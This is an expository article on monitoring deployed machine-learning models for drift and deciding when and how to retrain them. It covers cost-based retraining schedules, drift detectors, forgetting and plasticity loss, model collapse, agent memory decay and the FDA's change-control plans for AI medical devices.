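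### When the right answers come late

A lender that makes three-year loans has to wait three years to see how all of them turn out. In December 2026, its latest complete results come from loans it made in December 2023.

The lender can use partial results, but they are easy to misread. Suppose it made 1,000 loans a year ago, of which 100 will eventually default. So far 40 have defaulted, and hardly anyone has finished repaying. If the lender counts only loans with a known outcome, the default rate looks close to 100%. If it treats every unfinished loan as good, the rate looks like 4%, although it will end up at 10%.

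Comparing loans of the same age avoids both mistakes. If 4% of one year's loans defaulted within twelve months and 6% of the next year's did, the lender has a warning two years before the final results. It could still be a false alarm, since borrowers may be defaulting earlier but not more often.

Research on retraining often ignores the delay between a prediction and its outcome. Dasari tested retraining policies on data from LendingClub, a US lender, but the simulation revealed each loan's outcome immediately after the prediction. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, simulated delays for a system that learns from experience when to update a model that predicts late flights. The model's F1 score was 0.21 without a delay and 0.22 when outcomes arrived ten batches late. But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so flagging every flight would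 have scored about 0.30, and the timing of updates can hardly matter for a model this weak.

If the right answers don't become available on their own, the operator can pay people to check a random sample of predictions. With an error rate of 5% and a sample of 400, the estimated error rate has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, which is precise enough to detect a rise to 10% but not to 6%.

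### What NIST heard from practitioners

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, by Rao, Keller and colleagues, in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and the views of more than 200 workshop participants. It divides monitoring into six areas: whether a system still works as intended, whether its infrastructure is reliable, how people interact with it, whether it is secure, whether it complies with the law, and how it affects society.

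Drift belongs to the first area, where participants seemed more worried about how to measure than about what to measure. They wanted baselines for normal performance and thresholds for taking action, and they lacked good sets of correct answers to test against. One asked, "How to detect when a model becomes stale?" They also had not settled how often to check, or whether "continuous" monitoring has to be literally continuous.

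Rao and colleagues focus on generative AI, where the lack of known correct answers is an even bigger problem. A lender eventually learns whether a loan was repaid, but a company may never learn whether a chatbot summarized a document well. User feedback is a poor substitute, and one participant expected people to ignore pop-up surveys unless they were unhappy. Participants also found it hard to keep up with vendors' frequent releases. When a company rents a model, its results may change because the vendor released a new version rather than because the data shifted.

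The report is good evidence of what practitioners find difficult, but it does not test any detection methods or recommend a retraining schedule.

### Weighing retraining against errors

A detector can show that something has changed, but the decision to retrain also depends on money. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, add the two costs together. Time is divided into T periods. The model makes N predictions in each period, every error costs e, and every retraining costs c. For a schedule with r retrainings, where pₜ is the error rate in period t of whichever model is then in use,

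total cost = c·r + eN(p₁ + … + p_T) = eN(αr + p₁ + … + p_T)

with α = c/(eN). This ratio expresses the price of retraining as an error rate. One retraining costs as much as an error rate that is higher by α for one period. The cost c should include staff time, data cleaning and the risk of releasing a new model, as well as computing.

Suppose a company makes 10,000 predictions a month and each error costs $2. A new model is wrong 5% of the time, and its error rate rises by one percentage point every month. Retraining costs $1,600, so α = 1,600 / 20,000 = 0.08. A model's errors cost $1,000 in its first month, and this monthly cost rises by $200 each month after that.

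| Retrain every | Retraining, per month | Errors, per month | Total, per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| month | $1,600 | $1,000 | $2,600 |
| 2 months | $800 | $1,100 | $1,900 |
| 3 months | $533 | $1,200 | $1,733 |
| 4 months | $400 | $1,300 | $1,700 |
| 5 months | $320 | $1,400 | $1,720 |
| 8 months | $200 | $1,700 | $1,900 |
| Never, over 24 months | $0 | $3,300 | $3,300 |

The best interval follows from a short calculation. If the company retrains every k months, the model's average age is (k − 1)/2 months, so the average monthly cost is

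1,600/k + 1,000 + 200 × (k − 1)/2

Raising k lowers the first term and raises the last. The total is lowest where the two effects balance, at 1,600/k² = 100, which gives k = 4. In general, if the error rate grows by g per period,

k = √(2c / (eNg)) = √(2α/g)

Because of the square root, the interval changes less than the costs do. If retraining becomes four times as expensive, the company should wait twice as long between retrainings. Small mistakes in the estimates also add little to the cost. If the error rate actually grows by two points a month, the best interval is three months, which costs $1,933 a month, but keeping the four-month interval costs only $2,000 a month.

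The rule fails when ageing is not steady. Suppose the error rate rises by one point in the first month after every retraining and then stays at 6%. An analyst who measured only that first month would still choose a four-month interval. But in this case each retraining saves only $200, so the company should never retrain.

If a sudden break raises the error rate by ten points one month after a scheduled retraining, the extra errors cost $2,000 a month, or $6,000 before the next scheduled retraining. An extra retraining after the first bad month would cost $1,600 and could avoid up to $4,000 of that loss, if one month has produced enough new data to learn from.

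### A limit on the number of retrainings

Regol and colleagues also prove an upper bound on how often retraining can be worthwhile. Let L be the largest difference in error rate, in any test period, between two models trained one period apart. The best number of retrainings, r*, then satisfies

r* ≤ T − √(α/L)

To see why, take the best schedule with r + 1 retrainings and cancel the last one. The previous model has to stay in use for the remaining periods, of which there are at most T − r. It is also at most T − r periods older than the model it replaces, and each period of age adds at most L to the error rate. Cancelling the retraining therefore adds at most L(T − r)² to the sum of the error rates. If that is less than α, the last retraining was not worth its cost. (The formula can be one too low when α is less than L, because retraining in every period may then be best.)

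The bound is loose. For the company in the example, with L = 0.01 and 24 months, it allows up to 21 retrainings, while a four-month schedule uses six. It is more useful for ruling out retraining altogether, since it guarantees that the company should never retrain if retraining costs more than $105,800, although even a single retraining halfway through would stop being worthwhile at $28,800. On one of the artificial datasets that Regol and colleagues used, retraining stopped being worthwhile at an α of about 0.5, but the bound guaranteed this only above 0.96.

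### CARA

The square-root rule assumes that the operator knows how quickly the model ages. In *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023) propose a method called CARA that estimates the loss from keeping an old model as new data arrive. They give the example of an estate agency whose customers ask only about mansions. If the prices of studio flats change, the agency's model becomes less accurate on the market as a whole, but retraining it would do little for these customers.

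CARA therefore gives most weight to errors on cases that resemble what users are asking about. For a query q, a model M and a set D of cases with known answers, the estimated loss is

ψ(q, D, M) = average over (x, y) in D of sim(q, x) × loss of M on (x, y)

where sim(q, x) is close to 1 when x resembles the query and close to 0 when it doesn't. CARA calculates this for the current data and for the data on which the model was trained. The increase, added up over all queries, is the staleness cost. One version retrains when this cost passes a threshold, another when the total since the last retraining does, and a third at regular intervals. CARA finds the best threshold or interval by replaying past data.

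Mahadevan and Mathioudakis compared these versions with the error-based detectors ADWIN and DDM, and with the best schedule in hindsight. On electricity prices in New South Wales, the best schedule and the simple-threshold version of CARA both retrained 2.4 times on average across a range of retraining costs, while DDM retrained 12 times and ADWIN 20. ADWIN's total cost was 286% above the optimum on average, while the total cost of never retraining was only 17% above it.

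This comparison favours CARA because the total cost includes CARA's own estimate of staleness. ADWIN's extra retrainings helped somewhat on the electricity data, where ADWIN's accuracy on queries was 72%, compared with 68% for CARA.

In one artificial test, extra retraining lowered accuracy. The training data moved around while the queries stayed in one place, and the correct answers did not change. A model that was never retrained answered essentially all the queries correctly. When the drift detector ADWIN triggered about 32 retrainings, accuracy fell to 93%, presumably because each new model learned only from the latest batch, which was often far from the queries.

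### Forecasting a model's future errors

CARA estimates how stale a model is now. The method of Regol and colleagues, UPF, forecasts how accurate the current model and possible future models will be. It works in three steps:

1. Train a model on each of several past periods, and test each one on its own period and later ones. The main experiments used seven past periods.
2. Fit a simple linear regression that predicts the error rate from the training date, the test date, the time between them and a measure of how much the inputs have recently shifted.
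3. Before each period, use the forecasts to estimate the total future cost of retraining now and of waiting. Choose the option with the lower cost in a bad scenario, defined as the 95th percentile of the forecast.

With perfect information, UPF and CARA would choose the same schedule. UPF counts all errors, while CARA counts only those that a new model would have avoided. This doesn't affect the choice, because the two counts differ only by the errors that even a new model makes, which no schedule can change. The methods differ in how they estimate the costs. UPF also updates its forecasts as new results arrive, while CARA's thresholds stay fixed.

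Regol and colleagues tested both on seven datasets, over eight periods and a range of retraining costs. The table compares the average total cost of each with that of the best schedule in hindsight. The ADWIN column uses a 5% significance level.

| Dataset | UPF | CARA | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity prices | +6.5% | +12.3% | +16.0% |
| Artificial data, inputs shift | +2.8% | +3.1% | +21.7% |
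| Artificial data, answers change | +6.5% | +15.8% | +20.1% |
| Flight delays | +2.5% | +2.0% | +18.2% |
| Fake reviews | +1.4% | +1.5% | +1.8% |
| Reviews of video games | +0.6% | +1.0% | +1.5% |
| Wildlife photographs | +22.1% | +58.2% | +49.6% |

UPF was best on six of the seven datasets, and CARA was slightly better on flight delays. On the two review datasets, all three methods were so close to the optimum that the choice hardly matters. UPF's largest advantage was on the wildlife dataset, but that result comes from only three trials. Regol and colleagues simplified CARA by using its estimate of the total error instead of the increase in error since training, so the original version might have done better.

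A drift detector that ignores the cost of retraining triggers the same number of retrainings whatever that cost is, so it can retrain too often when the cost is high and too rarely when it is low. On the electricity data, ADWIN retrained once in both cases. When the cost was high (α = 0.9), the best schedule did not retrain at all, and UPF retrained 0.1 times on average. ADWIN's one retraining raised its total cost to 3.27, compared with 2.68 for the best schedule. When the cost was low (α = 0.1), the best schedule retrained 5.6 times and UPF 2.5 times.

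An operator can adjust a detector's sensitivity, but no formula converts a retraining cost into a significance level. UPF requires an estimate of α, which may be hard to obtain. In a test on one dataset, only large errors in α raised UPF's total cost by more than 1%.

### Schedules, triggers and forecasts

Dasari compared a fixed retraining schedule with two triggers, one that reacts to the recent error rate and one that uses ADWIN. Each policy could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times during a stream of 10,000 artificial cases, and the shift began halfway through. The table gives accuracy after the shift began for a model that stays frozen between retrainings.

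| Policy | Sudden shift | Gradual shift | Recurring shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never retrain | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Surprisingly, the schedule beat the trigger after a sudden shift, which is what triggers are supposed to catch. This was largely because the trigger's threshold was too close to the usual error rate. The usual rate was 23.8%, and the trigger fired when the average over the last 200 cases passed 27%. In a window that short, chance alone moves the error rate by about three points in either direction, so false alarms were bound to be common. When new models went into service quickly, the trigger policy had always used up its retrainings before the shift began.

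When each retraining took longer, the simulation blocked new ones until the current one finished. This prevented many false alarms and left some of the budget for later. Accuracy after a sudden shift rose from 49.3% to 71.7%, slightly better than the schedule's average. A trigger can therefore work after a sudden break if its threshold is well above the noise and the operator keeps some retrainings in reserve. Under gradual drift, ADWIN retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its budget, because the error rate never changed sharply enough.

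A fixed schedule suits a model that ages steadily, and the square-root rule gives a reasonable interval. It is also the safest choice when correct answers arrive late, because an error-based trigger would then respond to out-of-date errors. The schedule has to allow for the time retraining takes. In Dasari's simulation, a new model could take 520 steps to enter service, so when retraining was due every 500 steps, every other retraining was skipped.

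Triggers suit rare, sudden breaks in tasks where the right answers arrive quickly. They also did slightly better than the schedule when the shift kept reversing, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the reversals follow the calendar, a schedule timed to match them should work too. If the operator knows about a change in advance, such as a new law or price list, they don't need a detector.

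A forecast is most useful when retraining is expensive and the operator has results from several earlier models. It relies on past patterns continuing, so it cannot predict a shift unlike any in the record.

Detecting a shift and deciding when to retrain matter less if the model can learn a little from every case. When Dasari allowed such updates, the differences between the retraining policies and never retraining were too small to matter in practice. But the experiment used a simple linear model and gave it the right answer immediately after each case, which a lender could not do.

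An operator can also combine a schedule with a trigger for emergencies, which Dasari suggested but did not test. The company in the worked example could keep retraining every four months and add an extra retraining whenever a jump in errors would cost more than $1,600 before the next scheduled one. That means a jump of more than about 2.7 percentage points with three months left, or more than 8 with one month left.

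## How retraining works, what it can damage, and the alternatives

Once a company decides to retrain a model, its engineers must choose which data to train on and whether to start from the current weights or from random ones. A bad choice can make the new model worse than the old one on cases that matter. Some shifts can be corrected with less work than retraining.

### How much old data to use

Suppose a lender makes 100 loans a month and wants to estimate next month's default rate. The rate is about 10% and rises by half a percentage point every month. (To keep the example simple, the lender learns at once which loans will default.) If it averages the last k months, its expected squared error, in squared percentage points, is

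9/k + (0.25 × (k + 1))²

The first term comes from chance, since the default rate among 100 loans typically differs from the true rate by about 3 points. The second comes from the age of the data. They are (k + 1)/2 months old on average, and the true rate has risen by half a point for each of those months.

| Months of data | Typical error from chance | Error from age | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
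| 1 | 3.0 points | 0.5 points | 3.0 points |
| 2 | 2.1 | 0.75 | 2.3 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 2.25 | 2.5 |
| 12 | 0.9 | 3.25 | 3.4 |

Four months is best here. With ten times as many loans, two months would be best, because chance would matter less. Chance affects a more complex model more, and if that made the first term ten times as large, nine months would be best.

In *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025) prove a bound on prediction error that contains both terms, plus a third for patterns that the chosen type of model cannot represent. They conclude that analysts should choose the model and the training window together. Their method compares candidate pairs on past data, and how far back that data goes is set separately for each comparison.

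They tested the method on the returns of 17 US industry portfolios from 1990 to 2016. Their measure, R², is the share of squared error that a forecast removes compared with always predicting zero. The method averaged 0.049, 14% better than the best fixed window. In the 1990 recession it scored 0.027, compared with 0.009 for the shortest fixed window, and the longer windows did worse than predicting zero. But in the recessions of 2001 and 2008 a long window almost matched the method, so a crisis is not always a reason to discard old data.

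*Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) proposes a simpler rule: use the longest recent window that shows no significant shift. After a sudden break, the best length also depends on how soon the operator needs good results. In an experiment on detecting unusual cases, *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compared windows of 100 to 2,000 cases. The model with the longest window adapted more slowly than the one with the shortest, but ended up more accurate. To address this, the paper proposes running several models with different windows.

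The newest data aren't always the most relevant. A shop preparing for December may learn more from last December than from October. *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift* (2026) finds that favouring recent periods is right when the distribution keeps moving away from its past, but not necessarily when old conditions return.

### Which weights to start from

Retraining from the current weights, known as a warm start, is meant to save computation, but it can reduce accuracy even when the data have not shifted. Ash and Adams (2019) found this in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training* by splitting CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, into two random halves. They trained one network on the first half and then on everything, and another on everything from random weights. Both fitted the training images equally well, but with one common training algorithm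 the warm-started network classified 74.4% of new images correctly, compared with 78.0% for the other. With a second algorithm, the scores were 51.7% and 56.2%.

Logistic regression, a simple model that has no poor solutions to get stuck in, lost less than a point. Some training settings closed the gap for the deep network, but training with them took about as long as starting from scratch. The experiments didn't use data augmentation or learning-rate schedules, which are both standard techniques, so the gap may be a different size in a well-tuned system.

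Ash and Adams also found a cheap remedy, "shrink and perturb". Before each retraining, every weight θ becomes

λθ + a little random noise

with λ between 0 and 1. This keeps much of what the network has learned while making it easier to change. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (2025) reports that this method, or resetting only the network's last layer, occasionally beat training from scratch on one larger network.

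Developers of large language models have a strong reason to keep their current weights, because a single retraining from scratch may cost millions of dollars (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*).

### Catastrophic forgetting

Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities when a network trains further on new data. It can happen even if the old and new data don't conflict. For example, a model with two weights might output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In the old data the inputs are always (1, 0) and the right answer is 1, and training has produced the weights (1, 0). In the new data the inputs are always (1, 1) and the right answer is 3. Gradient descent, the usual training method, changes both weights equally and stops at (2, 1). The model now gets the new cases right, but it answers 2 on the old ones. The weights (1, 2) would have fitted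 both datasets, but they fit the new data no better than (2, 1) does.

Replay, which mixes old cases into the new training data, would have led to (1, 2). It requires extra training, and a company must be allowed to keep the old data.

Muttakhiroh and Fevens (2025), in *Tackling Distribution Shift in LLM via KILO*, trained a small language model on biomedical questions, science questions, tweets and news, one after another. With ordinary training, scores on the first three fell by 4.5 to 6.2 points. These figures should be read with some caution, because the paper also reports a 5.4-point loss on news, and no later training could have caused that loss because news came last.

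Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) ran much larger tests in *TiC-LM*, using 114 monthly snapshots of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, from May 2013 to July 2024. They trained a language model with 3 billion weights on the first month and updated it with each later one. For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with data cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the months up to its cutoff. The table shows perplexity on unseen web pages, relative to a model trained from scratch on the whole period. Lower is better.

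| Training method | Pages from the current month | Pages from earlier months |
|---|---|---|
| New data only | −1.1% | +8.5% |
| Half new data, half old | +0.7% | +0.7% |
| Equal share for every month so far | +4.5% | +0.1% |
| Half new, half old, with ever smaller weight changes | +1.6% | −0.2% |
| From scratch every two years | +3.8% | −0.3% |

Training on new data alone gave the best results on current pages and the worst on old ones. Replay removed nearly all the forgetting. The version that made smaller and smaller weight changes roughly matched the series of models trained from scratch on old pages and beat it on current ones, using 2.6 times less computation.

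The comparison favours updating because a from-scratch model could be up to two years old when tested on the current month, and because the last updated model had trained on twice as much text as the last from-scratch one. The last from-scratch model still scored slightly higher on 22 general tests, with 50.6% against 49.3%.

The right amount of old data also varied by subject. Compared with using only new data, giving every month an equal share raised perplexity by about 13% on the documentation of PyTorch, a programming library released in 2016, but lowered it by about 3% on the documentation of NumPy, a much older library. A developer who updates one model for both subjects cannot choose the best mixture for each.

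### Teaching a language model recent facts

Perplexity doesn't measure how many facts a model has learned. Öncel, Ali and colleagues tested this in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (September 2026), using six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights. They trained each model further on about 6 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of high-quality educational web text from after its knowledge cutoff, then asked it questions from the daily news collection of Dai, Teehan and Ren.

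On a combined score from 0 to 1, five of the six models improved on events after their cutoffs, and the average gain was 0.043. Five also improved on earlier events, by an average of 0.027. Across 13 general tests, each model's average stayed within a percentage point of its original score. The largest loss on any single test was 6 points, in common-sense reasoning.

Part of the improvement may come from getting better at a type of question rather than from new knowledge. OLMo2-7B's accuracy on true-or-false questions rose by 12 points for new events but by 17 for old ones. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of new knowledge, because accuracy rose on average by about 4 points for new events and half a point for old ones. Öncel and colleagues also tried several training settings per model and reported the best, so a developer should expect somewhat smaller gains.

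Many more answers changed than these averages suggest. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that each model newly got right or newly got wrong.

| Model | New events: gained | New events: lost | Old events: gained | Old events: lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-7B | 11.8 | 6.0 | 7.8 | 5.7 |
| OLMo2-1B | 11.3 | 8.2 | 15.1 | 11.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8 | 2.4 | 8.2 | 10.8 |
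| Gemma-3-1B | 6.2 | 1.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.2 | 2.1 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

If a model loses a correct answer about an event it had never read about, the earlier answer must have been a guess or an inference, so some of these gains and losses are noise. But across 191 combinations of models and settings, those that gained more answers also lost more, with roughly 0.6 more lost for each additional one gained.

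Catastrophic forgetting didn't occur because about 60 to 70% of the pages in the new crawls came from addresses that earlier crawls had already visited. Training on them amounted to unplanned replay. A company that updates a model only on its own new documents doesn't get this protection.

### New errors on old cases

A retrained model can be more accurate overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls these failures negative flips and measures them with

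negative flip rate = (cases the old model got right and the new one gets wrong) / (all cases)

The change in accuracy equals the share of cases the new model corrects (the positive flip rate) minus the share it newly gets wrong (the negative flip rate). If accuracy rises from 90% to 92%, the new model may have corrected 2% of cases and introduced no errors, or corrected 5% and introduced errors in 3%. Customers who relied on the old model's correct answers in that 3% will notice, and so will engineers whose software had adapted to the old model's mistakes.

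In *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023), retraining on the old and new data together improved accuracy but still produced many negative flips. The paper's remedy is to use weights between those of the old and new models. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when developers add new categories, because the boundaries between categories then have to move.

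Retraining with a new random seed would also flip some predictions even if the data stayed the same, because models that differ only in their seed, like the ResNet-50 copies of D'Amour and colleagues, disagree on some cases.

### Networks that stop learning well

Besides forgetting what it learned earlier, a network can become less able to learn new things, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare and colleagues measured this by training networks on a long series of equally difficult tasks. In each task, the network had to tell apart two kinds of object in ImageNet photographs, such as cats and houses. Networks got up to 88% of new images right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task, most did about as well as a linear model or worse.

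In another test, a network learned 100 kinds of object, five at a time, with all the earlier images still available. Its previous training helped at first, but by the end it was 5% less accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same images. Many of its units had become almost inactive, so it was effectively a smaller network. Dohare and colleagues fixed the problem by continually resetting a tiny share of the least-used units to random values, a method they call continual backpropagation. Penalising large weights also helped in many cases.

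Most companies don't retrain a model on thousands of unrelated tasks. Liu and Mou (2026), in *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, tested whether networks lose their ability to learn because tasks change abruptly. They had a network memorise random labels for images of handwritten digits, then replaced the labels and trained it again. After 50 such changes, its accuracy had fallen from 100% to the level of guessing. When they blended the old labels into the new ones in steps of 2%, accuracy stayed close to perfect. Random labels are an artificial task, but the result suggests that a slowly changing business faces less risk than the earlier experiments implied.

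Gradual change may only postpone the problem, though. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (*Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, 2026) trained language models with 5 to 314 million weights (not counting those that encode the vocabulary) on eight languages in rotation. After each full rotation, they measured how quickly a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. More training helped at first, but every model eventually began to learn Vietnamese more slowly. Three small models trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages also deteriorated, although one did so later than it had with the rotation.

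Larger models lasted longer. With P for the number of weights, the decline began after about

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

blocks of 5 billion tokens. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the problem by less than a factor of two. For a billion weights, the formula predicts a decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, roughly where an earlier study by other researchers had found harm from long training. But that is three times the size of the largest model in the experiment, the fit is imperfect, and the measured effects were small.

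The models that Öncel and colleagues updated show a similar pattern. Those with the most previous training for their size tended to gain the least from new text. The correlation was −0.63, which could easily arise by chance with only six models.

### Training on a model's own output

As AI-written text spreads across the web, new training data will contain more of it. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in 2024 that repeatedly training on a model's own output can cause what they called model collapse, in which rare patterns disappear first and the output later loses most of its variety. They trained each language model on text produced by the previous one, and after nine generations a prompt about church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

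Sampling alone can eliminate rare topics when each generation of a model trains on the previous generation's output. Suppose 1% of one generation's documents mention a rare disease, and the next generation trains on a random sample of 100. The chance that none of the 100 mentions the disease is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once that happens, no later generation can recover the lost information.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that people don't normally delete the old data. If synthetic text accumulates alongside the real text, they found, the models do not collapse. The simplest case is a model that estimates only an average. Let V be the squared error that chance adds when the model learns from one batch of data. If each new batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after k generations the expected squared error is

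V + V + V + … = kV

If the batches accumulate, batch k makes up only 1/k of the data, so its error moves the estimate by only 1/k as much. The total is then

V × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/k²)

which never exceeds about 1.64V. After nine generations the expected squared error is 9V with replacement and 1.54V with accumulation.

This result concerns errors from sampling. It doesn't apply if a model's output is wrong in the same direction every time, or if a company trains only on a short recent window of mostly synthetic text. Limiting the window to keep the data current can therefore remove the real data that prevents collapse.

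### Reweighting the old data

Under covariate shift, a developer may not need any new answers, because the old cases are still correct and only their proportions are wrong. Importance weighting corrects the proportions. Let r(x) be how much more common an input is now than it was in training:

r(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

Training then minimises the weighted average loss

(1/n) Σ r(xᵢ) L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ, w))

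The average of this weighted loss over old cases equals the average ordinary loss over new ones, because multiplying by r(x) replaces p_old(x) with p_new(x). To estimate r(x), a developer can train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. If the classifier gives an input a probability q of being new, r(x) is about q/(1 − q).

For example, suppose a lender's old data cover 900 employees and 100 self-employed people, but half of its new applicants are self-employed. Each employee gets a weight r of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each self-employed person gets a weight of 0.5/0.1 = 5. The model then depends heavily on the 100 self-employed people. The 1,000 weighted cases carry only about as much information as 360 ordinary ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size, (Σr)² / Σr².

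If the old data included no self-employed people, r(x) would be infinite for them and the method would fail. It also fails under concept drift. If self-employed people have become more likely to default, extra weight on their old records makes the model learn an outdated pattern more thoroughly. Label shift needs different weights, based on how common each answer is, as in the method of Lipton and colleagues. A network flexible enough to fit every training case perfectly may hardly respond to the weights, since it doesn't have to fit one case less well to fit another better.

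### Preparing for shifts and adjusting to them

Developers can also vary the training conditions before any shift happens. Tan and Motani's game program handled new positions of the blocked square far better after training with the square in three places instead of one. A hospital could likewise train its model on images from many scanners, or brighten and darken the images. This can prepare a model for covariate shift, but only for the kinds of variation the developers thought to include. It does not prepare a model for a new definition of a disease.

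Test-time adaptation adjusts a deployed model using only the inputs it receives. One version changes how the network normalises its internal signals. Networks often subtract a signal's training average, but this method subtracts its average over recent inputs instead. If a new scanner raises a signal by 0.2 for every patient, the new average also rises by 0.2, so subtracting it removes the change.

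The same adjustment does harm under label shift. Suppose a signal averages 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else. In training, 10% of patients had pneumonia, so the average was 0.1. In an epidemic, 50% have it and the average is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 instead of 0.1 lowers the adjusted signal by 0.4 for every patient, so the model misses more cases.

Another version changes the weights so that the model gives more confident answers on the new inputs. This can work if most of its answers are already right, but if they are wrong, it makes the model more confident in its errors. Neither version can correct concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

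### Retrieval instead of retraining

If a change can be written down, fetching current documents for a model to use can often replace retraining. This method, called retrieval, is how the AI forecasters that match superforecasters keep up with events. It suits changes such as a new price or return policy, and an engineer can correct a document or restore the old version in minutes. It works less well for changes in taste or fraud, because no document describes the new pattern. For example, current user histories were not enough to keep Yandex's ad model accurate.

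Even on news questions, retrieval does not fully replace newer training. Öncel and colleagues cite Dai, Teehan and Ren, who found that accuracy fell faster after the models' cutoffs and kept falling when the models could retrieve articles. The decline may have continued because the search missed the right articles, because the models used them badly, or because the later questions were harder, which is also possible in the group's other tests.

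### Agents whose memory gets worse

Many AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks over many sessions, retrieve information from a memory of their earlier work. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that measures how such agents deteriorate while their weights stay frozen. The memory changes with every session, and what the agent reads from it is part of the model's input, so this deterioration is consistent with the argument that a frozen model's expected error changes only when the distribution does.

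The benchmark generates a long series of conversations, typically 50 sessions, and inserts facts such as a user's budget or a project decision. It then asks about them at intervals. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems and distinguished four causes of failure:

- Compression: the system drops a detail when it summarises or rewrites its memory.
- Interference: the detail is still there, but similar entries crowd it out of the search results.
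- Revision: a fact has changed, and the agent gives the old value.
- Maintenance: an operator replaces the model that manages the memory, or makes a similar change, and stored facts disappear.

The table gives results for four of the systems with GPT-6 Luna. Interference is the drop in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts that were still in memory.

| Memory system | Facts missing at the end | Drop from interference | Changed facts answered with an old value |
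|---|---|---|---|
| Search over the full history | 0% | 37 points | 54% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 9% | 3 points | 6% |
| Running summary | 56% | 21 points | 13% |
| Memory that the system repeatedly consolidates | 97% | 17 points | 4% |

Searching the full history loses nothing but often returns the wrong entry or an outdated one, while a consolidated memory keeps up with changes but drops facts that never changed. The self-managed notes lost 76% of facts when the older GPT-4o mini wrote them and 9% when the newer model did. The newer model didn't reduce interference in the full-history search, where the drop was 37 points with either model.

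Upgrading the model can also cause damage. In the consolidated memory, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 at session 30 raised the share of stored facts missing at the end by 64 percentage points. The damage depends more on which model takes over than on how capable it is. When the newer Haiku 5.5 was used from the start, it lost 88% of facts in this type of memory, compared with 30% for Haiku 4.5.

AgingBench fills its conversations with similar and changing facts by design, so its figures don't measure failure rates in ordinary use. In one respect they may understate failures, because agents did worse when a task required a fact indirectly, such as writing an email to the user's gym, than when they were asked for the fact directly. Most of the failed replies still looked complete, so a user might not notice anything wrong.

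### Checking a retrained model before release

A higher average score can hide a lot of damage, so a developer needs more than one test before replacing a model. Testing the old and new models on recent cases that neither was trained on shows whether the new one has adapted to the shift. Testing both on a fixed set of older cases shows where the new model has become worse, and separating the results by hospital or customer group shows which groups it might serve less well.

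Testing both models on the same cases also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose that, out of 2,000 cases, the new model corrects 100 of the old one's errors and makes 60 new ones. If the models were equally good, the difference between these two numbers would have a standard deviation of about √160, or 12.6. The actual difference is 40, more than three times that. If the models were instead tested on separate samples of 2,000 cases, with accuracies of 90% and 92%, the difference would be only about 2.2 standard deviations.

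Regulators can build such checks into their rules, as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has done for medical software. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. If every retraining needed its own review, manufacturers would have a reason to leave ageing models in place. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA review future changes in advance. In December 2022, Congress gave the agency explicit authority to approve these plans. The FDA published final guidance on plans for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

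The guidance calls for three things. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update, and specifies the results a new version must achieve. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the protocol controls those risks.

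For example, the maker of a pneumonia detector might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. The protocol could require the new version to find at least as many cases as the old one on every type of scanner, using test images the developers kept out of training. If the new version passes, the maker can release it without another submission; otherwise, the old version stays in use. A change outside the plan, such as detecting a second disease, would generally need a new review.

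The protocol also has to limit how many versions developers can test. If they test 20 versions that are no better than the current one, and each independently has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Reusing the same test images for years has a similar effect, because developers gradually select versions that suit those images. The manufacturer therefore needs fresh test cases as well as fresh training data, and if a disease's appearance or definition has changed, doctors have to label both again.
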